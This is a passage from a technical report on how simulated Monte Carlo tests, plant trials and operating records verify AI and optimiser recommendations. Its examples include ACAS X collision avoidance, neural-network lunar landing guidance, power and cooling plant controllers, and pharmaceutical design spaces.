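The perturbation model must specify the size and duration of each error. An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² that lasts a minute moves an uncorrected vehicle by ½ × 0.05 × 60² = 90 m. If the error instead takes a new, independent value each second, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², the final position has a standard deviation of about 13 m.

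Feedback can remove much of this error. *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated Moon landings with both constant and step-by-step thrust errors. The mean landing error was below 12 m when an optimiser recalculated the route every 10 seconds, compared with 147 m without recalculation.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X is a family of systems that help aircraft avoid each other in the last minute before a possible collision. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots instructions such as "climb" or "descend", called resolution advisories. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows hand-written rules and projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. As traffic grew, TCAS issued many unnecessary alerts, and its developers found that small changes to the rules could have unpredictable effects.

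*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains how ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. For vertical advisories, each situation in the table is defined by the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. A collision has a large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one. A computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works backwards.

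A much simplified table shows the method. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1, each advisory carries a penalty of 0.01, and the aircraft collide if they are at the same height when they meet. Without an advisory, the height difference stays the same with probability 0.5, and rises or falls by 100 ft with probability 0.25 each. A climb advisory adds 100 ft with probability 0.75 and otherwise changes nothing. A descend advisory subtracts 100 ft with the same probability.

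| Steps left | Height above the other aircraft | Expected cost, no advisory | Expected cost, climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ft | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100 ft | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 200 ft | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 ft | 0.135 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 100 ft | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 200 ft | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The two-step rows use the lowest costs from the one-step rows. At 100 ft, doing nothing leads to a cost of 0.01 with probability 0.5 and a cost of 0.26 with probability 0.25, so its expected cost is 0.07. At 200 ft, the system does not alert because the small remaining risk has a lower expected cost than an alert.

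In flight, the exact situation is uncertain, so ACAS X averages the penalty for each action over the possible situations. If the height is equally likely to be 100 or 200 ft with two steps left, the average penalty is 0.036 for giving no advice and 0.011 for advising a climb, so the system advises a climb.

The resulting logic is optimal only for the assumed aircraft movements, pilot delays and penalties. Developers adjusted these penalties over 15 months, alternating between simulating encounters and changing the logic.

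### Encounter models and the risk ratio

To test the logic, engineers generate realistic encounters with an encounter model fitted to radar recordings. Katz and colleagues describe models based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. A typical model consists of two Bayesian networks, which are probability models of how variables depend on each other. One network samples the starting situation, including relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The other samples how speeds and turns change from one moment to the next. If air traffic control is in contact with both aircraft, the model samples their paths jointly, because a controller's instructions make the paths related.

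The main safety measure counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is

P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

According to earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (a ratio of 0.016) if both carry it and the pilots respond. An error in the total number of encounters cancels out of the ratio, but an error in their mix does not.

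The numerator of the risk ratio includes near collisions that the system causes. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) therefore separates unresolved near collisions, which would also have happened without the system, from induced ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters would end in near collisions without the system. If the system fails to prevent 2 of these and causes 1 in the other 9,900 encounters, the risk ratio is 0.03, of which 0.01 is induced.

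Validation studies typically simulate 100,000 to a million encounters for each altitude band and combination of equipment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X prototypes reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites a later study with European encounters. That study found a safety benefit of 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advisories and 47% when one pilot did not, with about 60% fewer advisories.

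### Putting sensor errors inside the loop

Those validation studies mostly simulated each encounter once, with exact altitudes, and added the effect of altimeter errors to the results afterwards. The Dutch study fed the errors into the collision-avoidance logic during each run. It used eight sets of 50,000 artificial encounters and simulated each one 20 times, for a million runs per set.

Its confidence intervals are calculated as if the million runs were independent, so they are too narrow for encounters in general. Repeated runs of a difficult encounter tend to fail together. If the outcomes of runs of the same encounter had a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval would be √(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 3.2, times as wide.

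When both pilots responded as instructed, ACAS Xa and TCAS II, the current version of TCAS, resolved almost every encounter on straight paths. In encounters with turns but no altitude changes, about 1 in 500 potential near collisions remained with TCAS II, compared with about 1 in 20,000 with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa's advantage was much smaller in encounters with altitude changes, at 11% without turns and 13% with turns. In encounters with altitude changes only, sensor errors increased the near-collision probability by about 120% for ACAS Xa and 70% for TCAS II.

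Adding altimeter errors after the simulation usually underestimated the risk, particularly for ACAS Xa. In encounters with turns only, the estimate was 38.8% too low for ACAS Xa and 5.3% too low for TCAS II. The shortcut assumes that an altitude error shifts the final separation by the same amount, but a small error can also change the advisory. In two runs of the same encounter, with only one pilot responding, different sensor errors led TCAS II to advise a climb in the first run and a faster descent in the second. The aircraft passed 1,380 ft apart vertically in the first run and 53 ft apart in the second.

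*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* suggests a possible reason for the larger bias with ACAS Xa. If the system's developers used the shortcut to judge each version, they may have favoured versions for which the shortcut was too optimistic. This would be another case of the optimizer's curse, caused by errors in the test method rather than in a learned model.

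ACAS Xa also caused more near collisions, relative to the number it failed to prevent, than TCAS II did. When flight paths included turns or altitude changes, ACAS Xa's probability of causing a near collision in an otherwise safe encounter was 7.6% to 21.3% of its probability of failing to prevent one in a dangerous encounter, compared with 4.7% to 8.6% for TCAS II. The study used equal numbers of safe and dangerous encounters, but close misses are more common than near collisions in real traffic. If miss distances were evenly distributed, the study's safe encounters would be about 22 times as common as its dangerous ones. Both systems would then cause more near collisions than they failed to prevent, although the total would still be far below the number without any system.

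### Flight tests and pilots

During ACAS Xa's development, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns. The aircraft stayed safely separated throughout, so the flights could not measure a collision rate. Engineers used the flight results to check and update the simulations, and the flights also exposed several performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary US operations led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn pilots before an advisory, and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

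The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. In its *ACAS Guide* (2025), EUROCONTROL covers TCAS II and ACAS Xa as systems for European operations, but notes that the forthcoming members of the ACAS X family were not yet approved there.

Monitoring of TCAS in service shows that engineers should not assume pilots will always respond to its advisories. The standard simulation model assumes that a pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds. In 80,955 encounters near large US airports between 2008 and 2016, pilots responded to only 62% of initial climb or descend advisories, excluding parallel approaches. In Europe, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that pilots often did not follow advisories correctly, and that some aircraft flew every day with TCAS out of service or unable to issue advisories.

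Validation studies average over pilot behaviour with the formula

P(R) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(only one responds),

where R is the probability of a response. In the Dutch simulations of altitude changes without turns, one unresponsive pilot multiplied ACAS Xa's near-collision probability by 9.6. With R = 0.9, the average is then 1.9 times the value for ideal pilots, and with R = 0.62 it is 4.3 times. This effect is much larger than the 11% difference between the two systems in the same encounters. The formula may exaggerate the danger, however, because pilots in a survey most often gave seeing or avoiding the other aircraft as their reason for not following an advisory.

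It also matters whether pilots reconsider. The ranges below cover both systems and all four types of path:

| Pilot behaviour | Near collisions left unresolved |
|---|---|
| Always respond in the standard way | 0 to 0.39% |
| 90% respond at first, and most of the rest respond later | 0.12 to 0.95% |
| 90% respond at first, and the rest never do | 1.0 to 2.1% |

In the last row, both pilots ignore the advisories in 1% of encounters (0.1 × 0.1), and no improvement to the logic can prevent this.

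### Collisions in the compressed ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also issues turn advisories. Its tables took up several gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in about a thousandth of the space. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined an early version with 45 networks.

Most earlier verification checked single outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead. A correct first turn doesn't guarantee safety, because the networks issue a new command every second and can reverse it. Bak and Tran therefore verified the whole closed loop:

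- They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed and heading.
- They traced each group backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have issued the required command.
- If a trace reached the edge of the system's range, 10 nautical miles away, it formed a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

They rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of states finite, then replayed the dangerous paths without rounding to confirm that the original networks failed too.

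The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. In one case, the uncrewed aircraft was already moving out of a faster aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the command switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but the networks received them as very different inputs.

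An earlier evaluation had simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 10⁻⁴. Those results did not show whether the noise or the networks caused the failures. Bak and Tran removed the noise and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two cases. Batches contained an average of 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were converging in altitude. At the lower rate, about 93% of batches would contain none.

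Sampling also missed failures at less extreme speeds. In the same-altitude batches, the other aircraft was always flying at 928 ft/s or more when a near collision occurred, but verification found a case at 390 ft/s. The uncrewed aircraft never exceeded 452 ft/s in the sampled failures, while verification found one at 882 ft/s.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the uncrewed aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof is for networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would need to include the rounding step for it to apply. The collisions don't show that the networks had a poor risk ratio, because the dangerous combinations may be rare in real traffic. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another approach, which combines networks with lookup tables that engineers can prove correct.

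### Rockets and landers

NASA might require a launch rocket to stay within a limit in 99.865% of cases, with at most a 10% risk of accepting a rocket that does not. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, calculate that verifying this takes 1,705 simulation runs without a failure, or 11,410 runs with no more than 10 failures. The reasoning is the same as for the 59-run reactor rule.

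Hanson and Beard's more distinctive advice is to sort uncertainties by when engineers will learn the true values. Engineers weigh the rocket's parts and test-fire its engine before launch, and they measure the wind on launch day, but some variation remains unknown until the flight. Hanson and Beard recommend building separate models of an unusually sluggish rocket and an unusually lively one, then varying mainly what remains unknown until flight day in each model.

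Suppose rockets differ in their propellant needs with a standard deviation of 3 tonnes, and flight-day conditions add an independent variation of 1 tonne. A test that combined the two would give a standard deviation of 3.16 tonnes, so a reserve of 9.5 tonnes would cover 99.865% of all flights. But a sluggish rocket that needs 9 tonnes more than average would have only 0.5 tonnes left for flight-day variation and a 31% chance of running short. Engineers who know that a rocket is sluggish can reduce its payload or decide not to launch it.

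Some researchers now propose guiding spacecraft landings with neural networks that take the spacecraft's current position, velocity and mass and return a thrust command almost immediately. *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes one approach, which trains the network to imitate optimal trajectories computed in advance. Because the training data lie mostly along these trajectories, a small error can take the spacecraft into a state for which the network has had little training.

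*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) compares a network trained by imitation with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a simulated landing on comet 67P without random errors, the imitation-trained network ended 102 m from its target with a velocity error of 0.12 m/s, while the reinforcement-learning network ended 5 m away with a velocity error of 0.016 m/s. The researchers then ran several Monte Carlo tests of 200 runs each, covering uncertainty in the starting state, the navigation estimate and the execution of thrust commands.

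Batches of 200 runs are large enough to compare typical landing errors but too small to support a claim about rare failures. Even if no run in a batch failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 1.5%, about 11 times the probability allowed in Hanson and Beard's example.

Larger tests can have the same weakness for particular faults. The 1,000 simulated Moon landings included ten rare faults, such as an engine shutdown or a stuck thruster, with a combined chance of about 2.5% per run. About 25 runs would contain a fault, or two or three for each type if all were equally likely, and the mean landing error would barely reflect them.

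### Independent physics and shared assumptions

The turbine studies used the same learned model to produce and evaluate each recommendation, whereas a flight simulation evaluates decisions using separate equations of motion. A bad entry in the ACAS X table does not change those equations, so the error can show up as a collision.

The perturbation models are also based on better evidence than the noise levels in most of the plant studies. Radar recordings provide aircraft paths, equipment standards limit sensor errors, and monitoring shows how pilots respond.

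The test is not fully independent of the design, because ACAS X's developers used simulated encounters throughout the 15 months of tuning. Drawing fresh encounters prevents the logic from fitting particular examples, but the logic can still adapt to errors in the encounter model. A model built from another region's radar data, like the European one, provides a partial check. For new types of aircraft, there may be too few recordings to build a model, in which case developers have to rely on expert judgement.

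Simulations can also leave out important physics. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) tests two rocket-landing controllers with 500 runs each, but assumes that all uncertain parameters are independent and ignores sloshing fuel and bending of the rocket.

A real flight can test the complete simulation, though usually only once. During the fine braking phase of India's Chandrayaan-3 Moon landing, the spacecraft stayed well within the range predicted by Monte Carlo runs, according to *Real-Time Retargeting Using Controllability Boundary for Chandrayaan-3 Lunar Landing* (2026). This suggests that the predicted range was not much too narrow, but it does not rule out a range that was far too wide.

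## Evidence from plant trials and systems in operation

A recommendation can pass every simulated test and still perform badly in the plant, so engineers need measured results as well as predicted ones. The value of a measured result depends on what it is compared with. Some teams compare a recommendation with the plant's past records. Others run a before-and-after trial, in which operators run the plant as usual, then adopt the AI's settings and look for a change. Switching the AI on and off many times, at random or on a fixed schedule, is more reliable because weather, demand and equipment are then similar in both modes.

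### The 0.76-point efficiency gain

Ashraf and colleagues call the 0.76-point average gain at the 1,180 MW plant "verified", but they compared their optimum with plant records and do not describe any period in which operators ran the plant at the recommended settings. They write of verifying the solutions "on the operation" of the plant in their methods, but refer to its "actual data" in their results.

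At 950 and 1,090 MW, the predicted efficiency and heat rate differed from the plant data by 0.04% to 0.5%. The 0.76-point gain comes from a second comparison, between the optimum and the plant's operation at the same power. The two comparisons presumably used different records, because an optimum cannot both match a record and exceed it by that much.

If so, the study shows that the plant has sometimes run about as efficiently as the optimum predicts, which rules out the impossible efficiencies that the unconstrained search returned. But it does not show that changing the settings would produce the gain, since the plant may have reached that efficiency because the air was cool or the compressor was clean.

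If weather alone made efficiency at 950 MW vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best tenth of the records would average 0.88 points above the mean without any operator changing a setting. That is more than the published gain. Weather could also contribute to the published gain through the optimiser, because outside air temperature, pressure and humidity are among the turbine variables it adjusts, and the published equations do not hold them at their actual values. The 577 records cover only about six days of operation.

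A real trial can take less than five days. If average efficiency over a four-hour block has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 14 blocks at the recommended settings and 14 at the usual ones would measure the difference with a standard error of 0.19 points. A true gain of 0.76 points would be four times the standard error.

Ashraf and colleagues apply the gain to gas plants worldwide and estimate that it could save 26 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. They allow for ±0.5 points of variation between plants, but not for uncertainty in the gain at the first plant.

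### Before-and-after tests in coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports trials of an AI system at coal-fired power stations in China. The system was trained with reinforcement learning on one to two years of operating records and on a simulator learned from those records. It recommends settings for the coal mills, air valves and other equipment, and operators make the changes by hand.

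The team installed the system at four stations and reported detailed results for six tests at two of them. Each test lasted between one and about two hours. Combustion efficiency, which is typically 90% to 94% in modern units, peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value, depending on the test.

"At most" matters because the highest of many fluctuating readings is nearly always above the first. If the readings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would average 0.46 points above the mean without any improvement. Other measurements suggest that the system did help. In one test the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping, and in another the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, so less fuel was wasted. But operators who watch a boiler closely during a test might achieve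 some of this without advice, and the team ran no comparable periods without it.

Zhan and colleagues state that the system operated safely at all four stations. They do not report how often operators rejected its recommendations or describe any Monte Carlo prediction of the gain.

The team did use a small perturbation test during training. For each simulated step, they added Gaussian noise to the inputs, calculated the variance of the simulator's response, and discarded the step if the variance was too high. Variance can also be low far from the data, as it was for the wrong turbine optima, so they separately penalized conditions that were rare in the records.

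### Alternating days in two cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with a much better design. A team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested an AI controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after each changeover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under AI control, the plants used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

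Alternating the two controllers daily removes most of the effect of slow changes. Suppose dirt in the chillers raises energy use by 0.1% a day. If 45 days of normal control were followed by 45 days of AI control, the dirt would add 4.5% to the AI's energy use and hide half of a 9% saving. With daily alternation, it would add only 0.1%. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller would also run on each day of the week once every two weeks.

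Random variation remains. If daily energy use still varied by 10% after the matching, 45 days with each controller would give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a 9% saving would run from about 5% to 13%.

The team had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the saving over an ordinary building's controls may be larger. The saving over a full year could be smaller, because the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons and the AI saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

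The AI had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It violated the measurement limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some of those limits were so tight that both controllers violated them, and the engineers revised them. The engineers also corrected software during the trial, so the savings were achieved with their help.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, so they could not make a meaningful Monte Carlo prediction beforehand. They also found that a low prediction error can be misleading. Because the rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, a network could predict the records well while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing between them. The team detected the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected.

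### Company reports from a chemical plant and a gas plant

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) reports that its AI controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The AI operated valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand because conventional controllers could not compensate for the weather and the varying supply of waste heat. According to the company, the products met their specifications and the AI needed "basically, no human intervention". Yokogawa (2023) adds that the trial continued for almost a year and that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control.

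These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The baseline is earlier manual operation, so changes in production or in the supply of waste heat could explain some of the saving, though weather alone is unlikely to explain 40%. Neither release defines an intervention or mentions a Monte Carlo prediction.

The engineers nevertheless prepared carefully. They trained the AI on a simulator built from the plant's design data, checked how it would have responded to past problems, and asked experienced operators to judge its instructions on live data before it took control. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place.

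Uniper's *Reducing Emissions and Increasing Performance in the Franken Power Plant* describes an AI that advises operators on the air supply at a gas-fired plant. The aim is to produce as much power as possible while keeping carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide below their legal limits. The optimum tends to lie at one of these limits, so the most useful result would be the share of time the plant spends above it. Uniper reports only that the recommendations improved conditions in the first days, and gives no baseline or measured effect.

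### An advantage that disappeared outside the simulator

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that directly compares simulation with operation. The trial used a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and two heat stores. The controller learned in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the factory. The researchers then ran both the learned controller and the usual rule-based one in the real network, with the same heat and electricity demand but different starting temperatures.

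| | Rule-based, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rule-based, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation but raised them by 4% in the real network, where the water was on average 3.5 K colder than required. CO₂ emissions were still slightly lower. Three days are too few to show whether the cost difference of 0.3 cents is real, especially with different starting temperatures, but the change in the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

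The simulator correctly predicted the rule-based controller's shortfall and predicted its cost to within 6%, but it was much less accurate for the learned controller. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, because the simulator's errors influenced the learned controller's training but not the design of the rules.

Signs of a problem had already appeared during calibration. Simulated electricity and gas use differed from measurements by 6% and 5% over two days, and several fitted parameters ended at the edge of their permitted ranges. This often happens when parameters compensate for something missing from the model, as in O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction. Lademann and colleagues also point to missing forecasts of demand and prices, and to how the training weighted future costs.

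A safety mechanism returned control to the rules whenever the storage temperature left its permitted range. The published results do not include the number of these interventions, which would help show how much of the network's stability was due to the learned controller.

Few studies include a real trial. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. Teams may be less likely to publish failed trials than successful ones, so the published savings are probably higher than a typical installation would achieve.

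### Testing a Monte Carlo prediction in the plant

Most of these trials ask whether the AI improved performance. A different trial is needed to find out whether a Monte Carlo test predicts the plant's behaviour correctly:

1. Choose the recommended settings and a number of separate operating periods, such as days.
2. Before each period, run the Monte Carlo test for the expected conditions and record a 95% response interval for each important measurement.
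3. Run the plant at the recommended settings, without changing the model or the intervals afterwards.
4. Count how many measured results fall inside their intervals.

Coverage, the share of daily results that fall inside the predicted range, should be close to 95%. Twenty days would be enough to reveal a serious problem, because if the true coverage were only 80%, there would be about a 1% chance that all 20 results fell inside the range. Smaller errors take longer to detect. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, an engineer needs 29 days without a miss, and to show at least 95%, 59 days.

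Very wide intervals can easily achieve high coverage, so a better check uses the position of each measured result among the simulated ones. If 300 of 1,000 simulated temperatures are below the measured one, its position is 30%. Over many days, these positions should spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If they bunch in the middle, the simulated variation is too large. If they collect at one end, the model is consistently too high or too low.

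A constant model error makes days of plant data less informative than they seem. In the two-loop example, hourly variation had a standard deviation of 4 °C and the unknown constant error had one of 6 °C, so the combined 95% interval is 500 ± 14.1 °C. Nearly all results would fall inside this interval at a plant where the constant error happens to be zero, but only about 70% would where it is +12 °C. The intervals could be correct on average over many plants and still look wrong at one of them, because all the data from one plant provide only one observation of the constant error.

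Engineers also need to agree in advance on how to treat operator interventions. If operators reduce the fuel flow whenever the metal gets too hot, the results won't show how hot it would have become. Engineers can either include the operators' reactions in the simulation or count each intervention as a failure of the recommendation.

Zhan and colleagues, Lademann and colleagues and the two Yokogawa releases report no intervals recorded in advance. The Chandrayaan-3 landing came closer to such a test, but a single landing can check coverage only once. The Darmstadt network would suit a proper test because the researchers control its demand. They could simulate the same three days many times with different starting temperatures and sensor errors, record the range of costs, and then run the real system.

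### How long failure-free operation has to last

Successful operation is direct evidence about the real plant, with no model in between, but it accumulates slowly. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the zero-failure bound applies with hours in place of runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the system must run without a failure for

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ hours.

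| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one plant | Time with 100 identical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row corresponds to the aircraft target that He and colleagues cite. Even without a failure, the 840 hours on the distillation column would rule out only failure rates above about one every 12 days. A failure-free year would still be compatible with a rate of three failures a year. One failure during the trial increases the required time by 58%.

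The formula assumes the system stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so strictly speaking each day tested a different controller. Earlier experience remains relevant if the changes are small, but the formula does not measure how relevant. Operating hours also have to include difficult conditions, and 100 plants running the same software may all fail in the same heatwave.

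Measuring the margin to a limit gives more information than counting failures. In the earlier example, the metal temperature has a mean of 500 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the higher limit is 519 °C. One hundred independent readings without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 3%. If the engineer also assumes a bell-shaped distribution, the same readings put the probability between roughly 3 in 100 million and 2 in 100,000. The extra precision comes from the assumption, because 100 readings rarely go beyond 511 °C and so contain almost no evidence about whether the distribution keeps that shape up to 519 °C.

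### Combining simulated and real trials

Researchers in robotics and automated driving have developed ways to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in a simulator with the same objects and starting positions. The differences between the paired results measure the simulator's bias, which they then remove from a much larger set of simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate is

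(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ,

where Yᵢ is the result of real trial i, fᵢ is the result of its simulated twin, and the second sum covers N further simulations. Suppose a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 real trials, but in 17 of the 20 simulated twins. If it also succeeds in 82% of 10,000 further simulations, the estimated real success rate is 82% − 10% = 72%.

The pairing helps only if the simulated robot tends to succeed and fail in the same cases as the real one. Let ρ be the correlation between the paired results, and suppose both have the same variance and simulations are unlimited. The variance of the simple estimate is then 2(1 − ρ) times that of real trials alone. If the engineer scales the simulated results by the best constant, a technique called control variates, the factor becomes 1 − ρ². The table shows how many real trials, combined with simulation, give the same variance as 100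 real trials alone.

| Correlation ρ | Simple correction | Best scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The simple correction is worse than ignoring the simulator when the correlation is below 0.5. Badithela and colleagues report that their method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, about the same reduction as the simple correction would give at a correlation of 0.6. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

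The savings can be much larger when the simulator closely reproduces recorded events. In driving data, *Sim2Val* (2025) reports that 138 real samples paired with simulations gave as narrow a confidence interval as 807 real samples alone. The correlation was 0.995, which by the formula above would allow a 100-fold reduction in real samples with unlimited simulations. The actual reduction was nearly sixfold, probably because the study had only 781 additional simulated samples.

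Both calculations require the paired trials to be a random sample of the conditions of interest. An engineer who ran the real trials only on easy days would measure the simulator's bias on those days and apply it to all the others.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without relying on their accuracy. The method tests each possible success rate by placing imaginary bets against it. Suppose the candidate rate is 80% and the bettor starts with one unit of money. A large bet multiplies the money by 1.2 after a success and by 0.2 after a failure. If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1, so the bettor has no advantage. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%, so the engineer can reject 80% if the money reaches that level. The rates that are not rejected form a 95% confidence interval.

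The simulators only determine how much to bet. If they correctly predict that the robot almost always succeeds, the bold bet reaches 20 units after 17 straight successes, whereas a cautious bet that multiplies the money by 1.04 after each success needs 77. A bad simulator therefore wastes real trials, but it does not make the interval wrong, provided that the real trials are independent and have the same average success rate, and that each bet is fixed before its result is known. The engineer can also check the results after every trial and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Chen and Weng demonstrate the method only on synthetic examples.

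Ruling out very rare failures still takes many plant trials. The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability that a case passes in simulation but fails in the plant. If 100 paired trials contain no such case, the 95% upper bound on that second probability is still 3%, however many simulations the engineer adds.

The methods could work well in a plant for average energy use or typical temperatures. Engineers could pick operating days at random, run the recommended settings on those days, and replay each day's measured weather and demand in the simulator. The days would have to be far enough apart to be nearly independent, and the trial short enough that wear and dirt did not change the plant's average performance.

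## What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators usually require assurance that a system will stay within its limits and let the developer choose the method. They rarely require a Monte Carlo test by name. US reactor rules, for example, require a "high level of probability" that limits will not be exceeded, and the 59-run calculation is one accepted way to show it. In drug manufacturing, simulation is an accepted but optional way to justify a range of operating conditions. A draft international standard describes several random-sampling tests for neural networks. The EU's AI Act and European aviation guidance call for evidence of robustness, which a Monte Carlo test could help supply.

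### The pharmaceutical design space

Drug manufacturers normally need a regulator's agreement before they change an approved process. They can avoid this by getting approval for a design space, a range of operating conditions within which the process may move. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) defines it as a combination of material properties and process settings that "have been demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". Moving within that space does not count as a change, so in principle an AI agent could adjust set points there without a new filing.

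The permitted range of one setting can depend on another. In one of the guideline's examples, more than 80% of a tablet's drug should dissolve. When the first setting is 46, the second can range from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first can range from 43 to 54. A manufacturer that prefers fixed ranges for simplicity has to use 44 to 53 for the first setting and 0 to 1.1 for the second. Ranges found by varying one setting at a time are not a design space, because they can miss interactions between settings.

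The guideline gives no minimum probability of meeting the specifications, and manufacturers do not have to find the point at which the process fails. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) says they also do not need to make full-scale validation batches at the outer limits of the design space, provided they explored it sufficiently during development. An optimiser tends to stop at such limits, so it could recommend a setting that has never been tested at full scale. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers Appendix* (2012) warns that a process run near the edge of its design space is more likely to leave it through ordinary variation.

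### Why overlapping averages overstate the safe range

A simple way to build a design space is to predict the average of each quality measure, map the settings at which each average meets its specification, and keep the settings common to all the maps. Peterson and Lief note in *The ICH Q8 Definition of Design Space* that many point-and-click statistics packages offer this method.

In *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2010), John Peterson, a statistician at GlaxoSmithKline, explains that because batches vary around their average, the next batch can fail even when the average is acceptable.

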